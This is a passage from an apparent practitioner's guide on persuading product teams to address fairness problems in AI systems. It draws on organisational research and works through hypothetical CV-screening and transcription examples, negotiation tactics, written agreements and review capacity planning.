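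The practitioner can also work backwards from a distant deadline. If the CV-screening model needs four months of new judgements from recruiters, three months of retraining, and two months of testing and paperwork, the work has to start by early March 2027 to finish by December 2. The team may find March more pressing than December, and it now has time for the expensive fix it would have ruled out under the old deadline. But the EU has already moved the date once, so she also needs a reason for the fix that would still hold if the date moved again.

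### Whether moral arguments work

Management researchers have for decades studied issue selling, meaning employees' efforts to get leaders to attend to a problem. *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) analysed 82 accounts of such efforts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the accounts came from managers at a single hospital and covered both successes and failures. An issue could be anything that might affect the hospital's performance, from an outdated practice to patient safety.

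The researchers sorted the managers' moves into three kinds. Packaging is how someone presents an issue, for example as a business plan. Involvement is whom they bring in, and timing is when they act. The managers also needed to know the hospital well enough to use these moves properly, such as by getting a business plan to the right person before the budget closes.

The managers described past events from memory, and knowing how an attempt ended may have shaped how they remembered their tactics. Dutton and colleagues present the results as managers' own theories of what works. The study gives practitioners a useful checklist, but they can't use it to estimate how much any one move improves their chances.

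*The money or the morals* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) found that moral language was more influential than economic language for social issues, especially when employees linked it to the organisation's values or mission. Employees, however, tend to believe that managers respond best to economic arguments.

The Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* describes several surveys and an experiment on issues such as protecting the environment, expanding health care and reducing poverty. Success meant influencing a manager, for example to spend time on the issue. The researchers think moral language worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing.

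Mayer (2016) had presented results on the same question in slides covering five studies. Employees reported which arguments they had used, and managers rated how effective the appeals were, which is a better test than asking employees to judge their own success. The business case had no effect. The moral case sometimes had a positive effect, and was most persuasive when it fitted the organisation's mission or values. That qualification matters because readers could easily conclude from the later paper that moral language always works.

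This doesn't necessarily contradict the responsible-AI practitioners who rely on business arguments, because their situation is different. A manager can feel proud of supporting a project on poverty but may feel accused on hearing that their own product mistreats people, and guilt can make people defensive as well as helpful. Giving an issue some time is also much easier than delaying a launch. Employees in the surveys may have saved moral arguments for managers who were already sympathetic, although the experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with product teams and fairness problems.

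Still, the research is a good reason not to leave out moral arguments. Scott Sonenshein, one of the researchers, advises listening closely to what a company tells itself and others about its values, according to Rice Business. If the chat company's mission is to help everyone stay in touch, the practitioner could tell the transcription team, "We say this app is for everyone, but it garbles one word in six for these speakers," and then give the cost of the fix.

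Appealing to a company's values only works if people there take them seriously. Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, interviewed 30 employees of five British technology businesses. They distinguish the values a company publishes from those that guide its decisions, and conclude that only the second kind support ethical conduct. The evidence is employees' own accounts, from companies that had agreed to take part in research on ethics, so it may be too favorable. Where employees joke about the mission statement, quoting it would probably do the practitioner more harm than good.

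### Avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics"

Some advocates instead avoid ethical vocabulary. One told Duran and colleagues that they tried not to keep saying "RAI" to their product team, and talked about good design from the user's perspective. Another had seen people so busy campaigning against the terms that they never got to the task. This advocate would drop the labels, ask the group to imagine three things happening over the next year, and ask how it could reduce the risk.

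The best reason to avoid terms like "fairness" and "responsible AI" is that they can lead people to dismiss a problem without thinking about it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing and interviewing staff at an organisation with a well-supported AI governance team. When they asked a data scientist about responsible-AI concerns on a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate fairness with race and gender, so anyone whose project didn't obviously involve either felt free to move on. A question like "Whose messages does the model get wrong?" is harder to dismiss and doesn't require anyone to hold a view on fairness.

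Avoiding the language of fairness causes problems that build up over time. Communication researchers cited by Duran and colleagues describe a "moral mum effect", a reluctance to raise ethical objections at work because it is awkward to suggest that a colleague is doing something wrong. They also describe "moral contagion", in which people who regularly raise ethical issues make it easier for others to do so, especially if they are leaders. A practitioner who always calls unfairness a quality problem may get the immediate problem fixed without making it easier for the next person to raise an ethical concern. She may also lose the team's trust if they discover that her "user research" was a fairness review.

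The avoidance also affects which problems a company fixes. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product a company can release. Practitioners get work done by presenting it as legal compliance or product quality, so the company deals mainly with problems that fit one of those descriptions. Problems that fit neither seldom get attention unless a crisis involves them. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

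Three interviewees were frustrated that much of their teams' effort had moved to legal compliance, leaving too few people for work such as explaining AI decisions to users or giving users more control. One felt that their team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products.

Arguments about product quality can also produce bad decisions, because a harmful change might look like an improvement by a simple measure of quality. At one social media company, leaders wanted to reduce all civic and political content because they thought users would find the platform more entertaining. A team working on information reliability had to point out that some of that content was socially valuable. Another interviewee worried about products that block or alter outputs containing certain identity terms. This lowers the risk of an offensive result, but it can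 also make the groups those terms describe disappear from the product.

A good reply to this criticism is that a narrow fix helps users more than a broad principle that is never put into practice. A wrongly suspended user benefits from the fix whichever argument persuaded the fraud team to make it. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026), a position paper, argues that responsible AI can't spread by criticising harmful systems alone. It also has to offer alternatives that companies could realistically deploy, which means pursuing ethical aims and business value together.

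But that reply only works when there is a business argument for fixing the harm. Suppose the practitioner finds that the transcription model produces obscene text for a few hundred users with a speech impairment. They are too few to affect the overall error rate, none of them has complained, and the company's lawyers see no clear breach of the law. Arguments about quality and compliance won't help her here, so she has to say plainly that the product is unfair to these people. That won't surprise anyone if she has sometimes said so about other products.

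A sensible compromise is for the practitioner to leave out labels such as "fairness" in a meeting when they get in the way, as long as she says who is worse off and how. In her written record, she can describe the harm in full and note any problem for which she has found no business argument. She can take those problems to a senior leader who cares about the company's values, or argue in moral terms for fixing them.

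### Stories for people who think the problem isn't theirs

Some engineers never consider arguments about fairness because they assume the subject doesn't concern them. At the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, governance staff had written templates and training, coached people and checked their progress, but data scientists still did the minimum. One skipped the fairness section of a design template and filled in only the part that helped with her immediate task. A team completed its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

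The researchers concluded that these people needed another template less than they needed a reason to care. They tried "sticky stories", short accounts of harm that the reader's own AI system might cause. The term comes from *Made to Stick*, a popular book about why people remember some ideas. The stories were meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's work.

In one example, a company uses AI to schedule lift maintenance. David is the only employee who uses the accessible lift. Because that lift gets so little use, the system keeps postponing its repairs in favour of the busy main lifts. The accessible lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps David for hours. Nobody intended any harm, and an engineer who knows about biased hiring software may never have thought of this kind of problem.

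A language model writes the stories from a description of the practitioner's own system. It combines kinds of harm with people who might suffer them, including people developers easily forget, such as film producers for a film recommendation system. It then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable, sharpens the details and selects the two most severe.

The researchers first checked whether this produced better stories than a single simple request to the same model. They compared 120 stories of each kind, covering 15 uses of AI. Another run of the model did most of the judging, after people had checked samples of its ratings:

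| Quality | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |

Relevance fell slightly because some sticky stories were too dramatic to be easy to relate to.

The main study tested the stories on 29 AI practitioners. People who don't care about responsible AI rarely volunteer for research on it, so the researchers advertised the study as being about ways to evaluate machine learning. They also screened out many volunteers who expressed strong interest in responsible AI, but five participants still turned out to be committed advocates.

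Each participant looked for possible harms in one of their own projects. They did this twice, using two different fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment guide. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to see ordinary stories or sticky ones. The averages were:

| Measure | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
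| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who saw ordinary ones, and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. They also seemed to think harder. Of the 17 people who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had read sticky stories, and only people who read sticky stories questioned their own assumptions aloud. Everyone who skimmed the stories, dismissed them or tried to copy them into the form had been given ordinary ones.

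One participant, who worked on AI that writes code, began by saying they didn't really believe in responsible AI. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. At first they found the sticky stories possible but very implausible. Then they conceded that a model could work worse for code written by people who don't use English, and admitted they hadn't known that such problems counted as responsible AI.

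The committed advocates did about equally well with either kind of story. This fits the idea that stories mainly help people who aren't already looking for problems, but five people are too few to be sure.

The study has several weaknesses. The groups differed before anyone saw a story, with the sticky group spending about two minutes less on the first task. Time is an imperfect measure of interest, because confused people also take longer. Participants could ask for up to three extra stories, and one who read five spent 31 minutes on the second task. Participants thought aloud with a researcher present throughout, which probably made them more diligent than they would be at their desks.

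It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little more than intentions and a conversation with their company's responsible-AI team. People who had acted were presumably more likely to reply, and nobody checked whether the changes helped users.

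Despite these problems, this is one of the few controlled tests of a method practitioners use to persuade colleagues, and the difference was large. Writing one such story by hand takes perhaps half an hour. For the fraud team, the practitioner might invent a florist who writes to her customers in Tagalog. She changes her phone number in the second week of February, and the model suspends her account. Nobody reads her appeal until after Valentine's Day, when her flowers have already died.

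The practitioner must tell the team that she made the story up. If an engineer asks whether it happened, she can say no and show him the 15 legitimate accounts in her sample that the model did suspend.

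## Getting a review done when goals and rewards count against it

An engineer who believes the practitioner's figures still has a quarterly goal to meet, and missing it to do fairness work won't get him promoted. The practitioner can't change that, but she can make the fairness work less work for his team, offer something in return, or bring in someone the team can't ignore. It makes sense to try these in roughly that order, because each strains the relationship more than the one before.

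### Adding fairness work to something teams already do

Piggybacking means attaching fairness work to a procedure that teams already follow, such as privacy review. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) took the term from research on environmental and social-justice work in companies and used it in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, a study separate from the 2026 review. They interviewed 17 people about how different roles work together on fairness, then ran five workshops with 12 people, six of whom had not been interviewed. The 23 participants had all worked on fairness before. They came from 17 companies and included data scientists, designers and product managers.

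One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, and the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. But every team already had to answer ten privacy questions before launching anything, so a teammate suggested adding fairness questions to that form. The data scientist made allies of the privacy team, and the fairness questions became part of the form. Nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them, because teams couldn't launch without completing the form. People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness too.

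This method needs a procedure that people take seriously and an owner who is willing to share it. Everyone in the study who piggybacked on privacy worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no similar procedure. When the method fails, it is usually because a team answers the questions and changes nothing, especially if it already treats the privacy questions that way. Privacy and fairness can also conflict, as when a privacy reviewer wants the company to delete data on applicants' sex that a fairness test needs. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to fund fairness work directly.

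Practitioners can also add fairness work to a one-off change that a team is already making. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, and five of the 16 had found this useful. One made a fairness change while the company was moving to new hardware. Another thought that a team already spending money on cleaning up data might as well check it for fairness. Such work takes little extra effort because the team is changing the system anyway, but the practitioner has to be ready at the same time as the team.

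### Helping different roles understand each other

A team that agrees to answer a fairness question may not know how. Deng and colleagues use "bridging" to mean helping people in different jobs understand one another's view of fairness. Engineers in their study tended to judge a model by its outputs. Designers and product managers knew more about what worried users but didn't know how to turn those worries into a test.

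One product manager turned some regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where everyone discussed what the model's errors meant for the people using it. A designer ran workshops using a deck of cards with a hundred questions about ethics and product design. A machine-learning engineer at a small start-up kept getting the same questions about fairness, so they wrote a crash course in their spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees.

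Bridging requires regular meetings with both groups, but colleagues often expect one workshop to settle the matter. When a designer scheduled a second, a data scientist asked whether they didn't already have the answer. The person doing the bridging can also end up with everyone else's work. A research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving the research scientist to finish the job. A practitioner can reduce this risk by giving someone else a task at the end of each meeting.

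### Borrowing people and trading favours

Most fairness tests need some of an engineer's time, and practitioners have to be careful how often they ask for it. "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much," said a practitioner in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. A small request with an end date, such as one engineer for two days before the end of the month, is easier to grant than a general appeal for support. Practitioners should ask the engineer to do the hardest part first, because the manager may take the engineer back as the launch approaches.

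Offering the engineer an interesting problem also helps. Seven of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed said their coworkers saw responsible-AI work as grunt work. On the CV-screening model, the practitioner could label the data herself and ask the engineer to work out why the model penalises career breaks. Two interviewees, both at companies with no more than 100 employees, instead funded fairness projects with outside grants, which gave them time for longer investigations.

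Practitioners can trade help for access only if they have something the team wants. One practitioner interviewed by Wang and colleagues offered to reduce compliance paperwork for teams that could show they were dealing with responsible-AI concerns. The same person also used paperwork as a threat, since "you can just kind of lean on people". Practitioners without control over paperwork can offer to find test data, draft part of the launch documents or answer a customer's question about bias.

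These trades go wrong when the practitioner gives up a safeguard. A team that writes an impressive fairness plan may still have a risky product, and she is less likely to notice the risk if she has excused the team from the paperwork. She should offer to remove only forms that weren't helping to find problems.

### Accepting part of a fix

Four of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had agreed with product teams to spread fixes over several releases. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees likewise tried to be "a steering wheel" rather than a gate, because teams would otherwise ignore them, but was unhappy about it, saying "you're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach".

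Another interviewee used "time-boxes", in which the team delays its launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it is working on fairness meanwhile. Teams find this easier to accept because they know when the delay will end. But effort is hard to enforce, and Wang and colleagues point out that effort doesn't help users if the product still harms them. A practitioner would do better to agree with the team on a specific test result that the product must reach by the end of the period.

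A partial fix is worth accepting if it helps someone now and doesn't make the full fix harder. When it fails, it is usually because the rest of the fix is never made. Practitioners who only bargain over fixes also take the launch for granted, so they never suggest leaving AI out of the feature. Several people in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* gave examples where that was the right solution.

### Using policy, sponsors and escalation

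The advocate who compared company policy to a hammer recommended using it gently. For example, a practitioner might mention at the first meeting that the rules require a bias test and offer to run it, so that the team learns about the rule without feeling threatened. Another advocate told Duran and colleagues that their company's review committee had introduced a minimum standard that products had to meet before shipping.

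Holding policy in reserve works only if the policy covers the product and somebody will enforce it. If the practitioner threatens to invoke a rule and leaders let the product launch anyway, other teams will conclude that the rule is optional.

A sponsor is a senior leader who uses their authority to back the practitioner's work. Four people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said sympathetic executives and managers had pushed for fixes even when product leaders disagreed. But a former ethics worker in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it might delay a launch, because they had no incentive to. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues thought executives also avoid setting a precedent that others could hold them to later.

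The practitioner should ask a sponsor for something specific. A vice-president who would never block a launch might still lend an engineer for two weeks, or ask the product manager at a meeting for the women's pass rate. A programme that relies on one sponsor will be in trouble when that person leaves.

Escalating means taking a disagreement to someone more senior than the product manager. A former employee of a large technology company said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. The company had no process for raising such objections, so she had to appeal to its leaders.

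Escalation does less damage if the product manager isn't surprised by it. The practitioner can suggest that they go to the executive together, with one page on which each has described their own position. The executive can then choose between two priorities without having to work out who is telling the truth. If the practitioner escalates every month, executives may start to wonder whether she can work with anyone. If she loses, product teams learn that nobody senior will back her, which weakens her position in the next negotiation. Escalating may also harm her personally. She should still escalate if the harm at issue is serious.

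### What has moved companies in the past

People outside the company can sometimes apply pressure that its employees can't. Between July and September 2023, Wang and colleagues interviewed people from industries including finance, healthcare and entertainment. They asked what had led companies to give responsible AI a higher priority, and who could use each influence.

| What moved companies | Who can use it | What can go wrong |
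|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Journalists, people who maintain databases of AI failures | Companies hide their fairness work in case someone criticises it |
| Customer demand | Consumers, business customers | It matters more in some industries than in others |
| Regulation | Policymakers | Unclear rules make companies afraid to measure unfairness |
| Funding and the economy | Founders, investors | Support shrinks in a downturn |
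| Business goals | RAI practitioners | Companies claim to be responsible without doing much |
| Company culture and personal conviction | Executives, educators | Well-meaning people start work they don't know how to do |
| Ease | RAI practitioners, researchers | The easiest fix leaves the cause in place |

Every interviewee mentioned the fear of bad press, and six found it useful to have a list of other companies' failures ready. A practitioner can prepare a brief in advance and present it when a newspaper criticises another company's hiring software. She could also ask a consultant who already works for the company to raise the problem, since one interviewee at a finance company had heard that outside advisers can get some things done more easily than employees.

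Companies also fear lawsuits they would probably win. One interviewee said that even a weak case might reach discovery, when the other side can demand internal documents. This gives a company a reason to fix a known problem but also to avoid writing it down.

Wang and colleagues don't claim that any of these influences is sure to work. They asked about past successes, so the study can't show how often the same approach failed. Two of the three authors also worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. Rakova and colleagues reported that their workshop produced a recommendation to coordinate pressure from inside and outside a company. An employee who does this by leaking findings takes a far bigger risk than one who forwards a published article.

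### When a team asks for a threshold

The engineers who responded to a fairness tool by asking "What's the threshold?" may have been offering to do the work. Teams that ask this are often willing if someone tells them when to stop. A practitioner who answers that no number can capture fairness may be right, but she has turned down the offer. If she invents a threshold of 85%, the team will probably stop there and cite her when someone complains.

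She can instead propose a target for one product and one release, with a reason for it and a date to revise it. She might find one by asking what the team already tolerates. Suppose the hypothetical transcription team would refuse to ship a model that made twice as many errors on one brand of phone as on another. Its model gets 2.7 times as many words wrong for some accents as for others (16% versus 6%), so it fails a standard that the engineers already accept for phones.

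A product manager in Deng and colleagues' study scored models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that came without fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. But a team could score well by thoroughly analysing a serious fairness gap and not fixing it. Another product manager found that numbers made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but admitted that "a lot of nuances of fairness" were lost. A score is more useful if the practitioner also shows the team a few of the cases behind it.

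### Four ways to deal with the CV-screening gap

The applied scientist whose colleagues dismissed the findings in advance also heard, "You have 3 months before we ship". Three months is enough time for many fixes, but this team had given no sign that it would change the product. A practitioner in that position should first ask what can still change, which might be the ship date, the features or the first group of users. If only the documentation can change, a sponsor will help her more than another test.

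Suppose the chat company's recruitment software team is about to release a new version of its CV-screening model for the next hiring round. The practitioner tests it on last round's 1,400 applications and gets the same pass rates as before, 30% for men and 21% for women. Recruiters have now read all the applications, and the model passes 70% of the qualified men but only 50% of the qualified women (80 of 160). At the men's rate, it would pass 112 of those women, so by that standard it rejects 32 too many.

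She draws up this comparison, assuming that the next round will resemble the last:

| Option | Time | Cost | Extra qualified women rejected per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch unchanged | None | None | 32 |
| Quick adjustment: remove the career-break feature | 2 days, plus a week of testing | One engineer | 20 |
| Limited release: the model screens half the applicants and recruiters read the rest | A few days to set up | 70 hours of reading, plus 5 hours a week of monitoring | 16, or 10 with the quick adjustment |
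| Small retraining | 10 weeks | Two engineers and 60 hours of recruiters' time | About 8, if it works |
| Delay until the retraining is done, while recruiters read everything | 10 weeks from the decision | The retraining, 140 hours of reading and a late launch | 0 during the delay, then about 8 |

The figure for the quick adjustment comes from a trial on last round's applications, and the figure for retraining is a guess. The limited release and the delay both depend on recruiters treating men and women alike, which she should check. The old version of the model has the same gap, so postponing the new one helps only if recruiters take over the screening.

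The table leaves out the fastest option, adding points to every woman's score. An engineer could do this in an afternoon, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars adjusting scores or using different cut-offs for men and women on employment tests. Lawyers might argue about whether a CV-screening model counts as an employment test, but the company shouldn't risk it. Removing a feature for all applicants is safer, though a lawyer should still check how the team chose the feature.

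Using data on applicants' sex can raise legal questions, even when the aim is to measure or reduce a gap. Some of Wang and colleagues' interviewees found the rules unclear, and one sometimes used people's pronouns instead because their company believed it couldn't use gender. That substitution is risky, since a court could easily treat pronouns as a stand-in for sex. Another interviewee had more productive conversations with their company's lawyers after reading research that connected the law to particular technical methods.

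### Negotiating with 12 weeks left

The full retraining in the practitioner's brief won't fit into 12 weeks, because the engineers would need three months after the recruiters finished their new judgements. She proposes a smaller version. Two recruiters spend two weeks reassessing 600 applications, at six minutes each. These come from earlier rounds so that the team can keep last round's applications for testing. Two engineers then spend six weeks on retraining, and testing takes another two, which leaves two weeks to spare.

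The product manager likes the idea, but he has promised both engineers to a new search feature for recruiters. The practitioner has already persuaded the head of recruitment to provide the 60 hours. She suggests asking the same person whether the search feature could come six weeks later. The head of recruitment has read the brief and agrees to the delay.

The manager is still worried about his launch date. They agree that an engineer will remove the career-break feature in the first two weeks, whatever happens with the retraining. If the retrained model isn't clearly better by week ten, the team will launch the adjusted one. He can now agree to the retraining without risking the launch.

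### Negotiating with two weeks left

With two weeks left before launch, retraining would delay it by eight weeks. The product manager says the model is finished and offers to look at fairness next quarter. He may be acting in good faith. An interviewee who worked in finance told Wang and colleagues that 80% of the models at the interviewee's company were never used, so fairness staff couldn't join every project at the start.

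The practitioner asks for the quick adjustment first. It takes seven working days, so an engineer has to start by the middle of this week. The manager agrees because the date doesn't change.

She asks for the limited release, and he objects that half a launch will look like a failure. She offers to arrange the 70 hours of recruiter time and suggests announcing the first round as a pilot. He accepts, on condition that the model can screen everyone once it has been retrained. The agreement leaves about 10 extra qualified women rejected in the next round, down from 32.

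Whether she should have held out for a delay is debatable. A delay would have spared about 10 more women in that round, but it would have required another 70 hours of reading and made the launch late. The women have no say in the decision. If the product were the fraud model, which can cut people off from their income, a delay would be much easier to justify, and she should escalate before accepting less.

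Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees defended releasing new products early and fixing problems as they appeared. One was comfortable with a product the company had marketed as experimental, because "everyone's aware that it's going to mess up". That is reasonable for people who choose to try such a product, but job applicants don't choose the model that screens them and can't tell when it makes a mistake, so the company has to look for mistakes itself.

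### What to get in writing

The practitioner sends the product manager an email that afternoon, with a copy to the head of recruitment:

> Here is what I think we agreed. Please send me any corrections by Thursday. An engineer will remove the career-break feature before launch on 1 March. In the first round, the model will screen half of the applications, chosen at random, and recruiters will read the rest. Each week, a recruiter will also read 50 applications that the model rejected, and I'll send the results to you both. Once the model has screened 100 women, I'll compare pass rates. If the women's rate is below 70% of the men's, recruiters will read every application the model rejected before we send any rejections. The engineering manager will start the retraining on 8 March, and I'll have test results by 17 May. If we don't have a better model by then, recruiters will take over all screening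 unless the head of recruitment decides otherwise in writing. I recommended delaying the launch until after the retraining, but you decided against this because of the date.

The most important condition is the one that applies if nobody acts, because it requires someone to sign off on keeping a model they know is unfair. Otherwise, the team could postpone the retraining every quarter without ever deciding to abandon it.

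The email uses job titles instead of names because a reorganisation could move people to other roles. It also sets a minimum number of applicants for the comparison. With only 20 women, two more or fewer passes would change their pass rate by ten percentage points. Chance could still produce a low ratio with 100, but a false alarm would only mean some extra reading for recruiters.

Some ethics teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study set up working agreements or shared performance goals with product teams. With these, practitioners don't have to renegotiate the same points at every launch.

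The company's lawyers may ask her to keep such findings out of ordinary email, in case a lawsuit exposes them. She can follow their advice about where to record a finding, but she shouldn't agree to leave it unrecorded.

### Changing a company from inside

In 1995, the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully introduced the term "tempered radicals" for people who are committed both to their employer and to a cause in tension with it. Rakova and colleagues, drawing on Meyerson's later work, describe such people as changing companies through small, persistent steps. They rely on the legitimacy and support they have built at work. Many responsible-AI practitioners fit this description, since they want to change companies that also control their careers.

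In *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) studied a similar group, user-experience professionals, who research and design how people use a product. Wong interviewed people at large technology companies and observed professional meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those who wanted their companies to pay more attention to social values often used "soft resistance", subtly turning existing practices towards different ends while appearing to do business as usual. For example, they might include a wider range of people in user research.

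*Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work* (2021) reports that professionals used these tactics to gain room to apply their expertise to questions of values, to help colleagues see why values mattered, and to change how the company worked. The paper calls the tactics "partial" because they often rely on the technology industry's way of thinking. For instance, a designer might defend a neglected group of users as an untapped market. This may get the group a better product, but it also accepts that their needs count because they have money to spend.

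The paper still argues that soft resistance can lead to real change. Ahlawat and colleagues add that outsiders may see such tactics as weak while people inside the company see the person using them as radical. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) criticises design researchers for focusing on tools, which do little about business priorities or some workers' lack of power.

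People who had rejected a separate checklist let the fairness questions on the privacy form through because they looked like part of an ordinary procedure. But the company's leaders never had to decide that fairness mattered, so a new head of privacy could delete the questions to shorten the form and might not have to explain why.

### When quiet bargaining becomes concealment

Working quietly is different from deceiving people. The data scientist who added those questions had the privacy team's support, and everyone who filled in the form could read them. Suppose a practitioner instead asked for applicants' data for a privacy check and then used it for a fairness test. The people responsible for the data would have approved its use without knowing what it was for. Even if the test helped applicants, colleagues would have good reason to distrust her next request.

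A more tempting case is a product manager who offers to fix the CV-screening model if the practitioner doesn't tell the head of recruitment about the gap. She should refuse, even though the deal would spare him embarrassment and give future applicants a better model. The head of recruitment is responsible for the company's hiring, including the women it has already rejected, and can't do anything for them without knowing about the gap. The practitioner can offer to let the manager report it himself by Friday, so that he can present the fault and the fix together.

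Complicity is harder to recognise because nobody has to lie. Once the practitioner reaches an agreement, the team can truthfully say that responsible-AI staff reviewed its model, and many people will take this to mean the model is fair. Her best defence is that the model would have launched anyway, and that rejecting 10 extra women is better than rejecting 32.

That is a good defence of one launch, but it gets weaker with repetition. If a team has promised three later fixes and delivered none, she has little reason to believe a fourth promise, and her cooperation mostly helps the team look careful. She should keep count of the promised fixes and how many were delivered. She can also ask for the launch documents to be specific, for example by stating that she reviewed the model and recommended a delay.

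A practitioner should stop bargaining and go to the legal department or a senior leader if the harm is severe or hard to reverse, or if someone asks her to mislead the people responsible for it. "Dave", the practitioner in trust and safety, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he feared having to "be the whistle-blower" if a problem surfaced around a launch. He had found that he had no protections.

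The practitioner can find out well before a launch who has the power to stop it, how to reach them, and what protection the company gives people who raise concerns. Two weeks before the launch is a bad time to work this out alone. If she considers taking a problem outside the company, she should first talk to a lawyer who doesn't work for it.

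## Turning voluntary reviews into a required step

The email about the CV-screening model commits one team to a review for one launch. At the next launch, a different product manager can decline, and the practitioner has to start persuading again. If the company requires reviews before release, she can skip that argument and reach teams that would never have volunteered. But her team then has to review products on time whether or not it would have chosen them, and somebody has to be willing to hold up a launch.

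### From a pilot to a company rule

The table below shows a plausible path for this change rather than one company's history, because Ahlawat and colleagues heard about its stages from people at different companies. The timings are untested suggestions.

| Step | Support it needs | When to push for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with one team | A willing product manager and a few days of an engineer's time | Months before the team's next launch |
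| Optional process for all teams | A written procedure and people with time to recruit teams | When the pilot team says it would do it again |
| Named contacts and shared targets | Managers on both sides who will put the work in their official goals | Just before teams set their quarterly goals |
| Requirement before release | A senior leader who will delay a launch, and enough reviewers | After a crisis or before a new law, if the process already works |
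| Metrics in the company's testing platform | An engineer and the agreement of the team that runs the platform | When that team is already changing its reports |

Persuading product teams to do a voluntary review takes persistence. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get them to take part. By the time leaders made the review compulsory, ethics teams had learned what worked and product teams had got used to the idea.

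Suppose 20 teams at the hypothetical chat company try the review form while it is optional, and 12 of them ask what "affected group" means. The practitioner can rewrite the question before reviews become mandatory. She can also record how long each review takes, so that she can support a later request for staff. But the process may stay optional for years, with only teams that already support it taking part. To reduce that risk, she could ask her sponsor before she starts to set a date for deciding whether to require it.

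If a shared target only requires teams to hold a review, they can meet it and ignore the findings. A better target would require them to fix every serious finding within a quarter or get a written exception.

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that leaders' support matters more for new procedures than for new technical tools. A release procedure affects many teams with different goals, and only someone above those teams can make them follow it. A metric needs agreement from only one or two teams, and ethics staff often have the skills to build it. A practitioner without a sponsor may therefore do better starting with the last row of the table.

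Many companies test changes with A/B tests, which compare users who see a change with users who don't. Some ethics teams had added fairness or toxicity metrics to the platform that runs these tests, so engineers automatically saw them beside the business metrics. An update to the transcription model might cut the error rate from 6% to 5.7% for common accents but raise it from 16% to 17% for other accents. The overall rate would fall from 6.5% to about 6.3%, so the update would look like an improvement unless the report also showed the rate for other accents.

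The engineer can still ship an update that widens the gap. An interviewee whose team had added a fairness metric to such a platform said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. The company could require a manager's approval for any update that widens the gap by more than a set amount, but this new procedure would need a leader's support.

After a crisis, leaders may want to require fairness reviews immediately. If the practitioner has only an untested form, the company may be stuck with it for years, so she should draft the requirement while reviews are still voluntary.

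### How many launches five reviewers can handle

A requirement fails quickly if reviews become a bottleneck. Suppose the chat company launches 200 products and features a year and a full fairness review takes 15 person-days, for a total of 3,000 person-days. The company's five reviewers each work about 220 days a year, or 1,100 days in all, so they could fully review only about 73 launches. Reviewing all 200 would take 14 reviewers.

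The usual answer is triage, a quick look at every launch to decide how much review it needs:

| Work | Launches | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Full review of high-risk launches | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| Short review of medium-risk launches | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Nothing further for low-risk launches | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **880** |

This leaves 220 days spare, or one reviewer's working year. If 58 of the 100 riskier launches needed a full review instead of 40, the total would be 1,096 days, which would only just fit.

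The five reviewers have enough time over the year, but they could run short in a single quarter. Together they have 275 days per quarter, and if half of the year's high-risk launches come in the same quarter, the full reviews for those launches alone will take 300. Product managers will then complain about the queue, and leaders may start granting exemptions. The practitioner can reduce this risk by asking teams to submit products when they start collecting data, months before launch, and by promising a triage decision within two working days.

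### What triage misses

Half a day is enough to read a form and ask a few questions, but not to test anything. Triage therefore depends on what the product team knows. A data scientist who mistakenly believes that fairness doesn't apply to their model will say so on the form. The questions on the form should cover facts that the team can't easily get wrong, such as whether a mistake could cause someone to lose money, work or access to their account.

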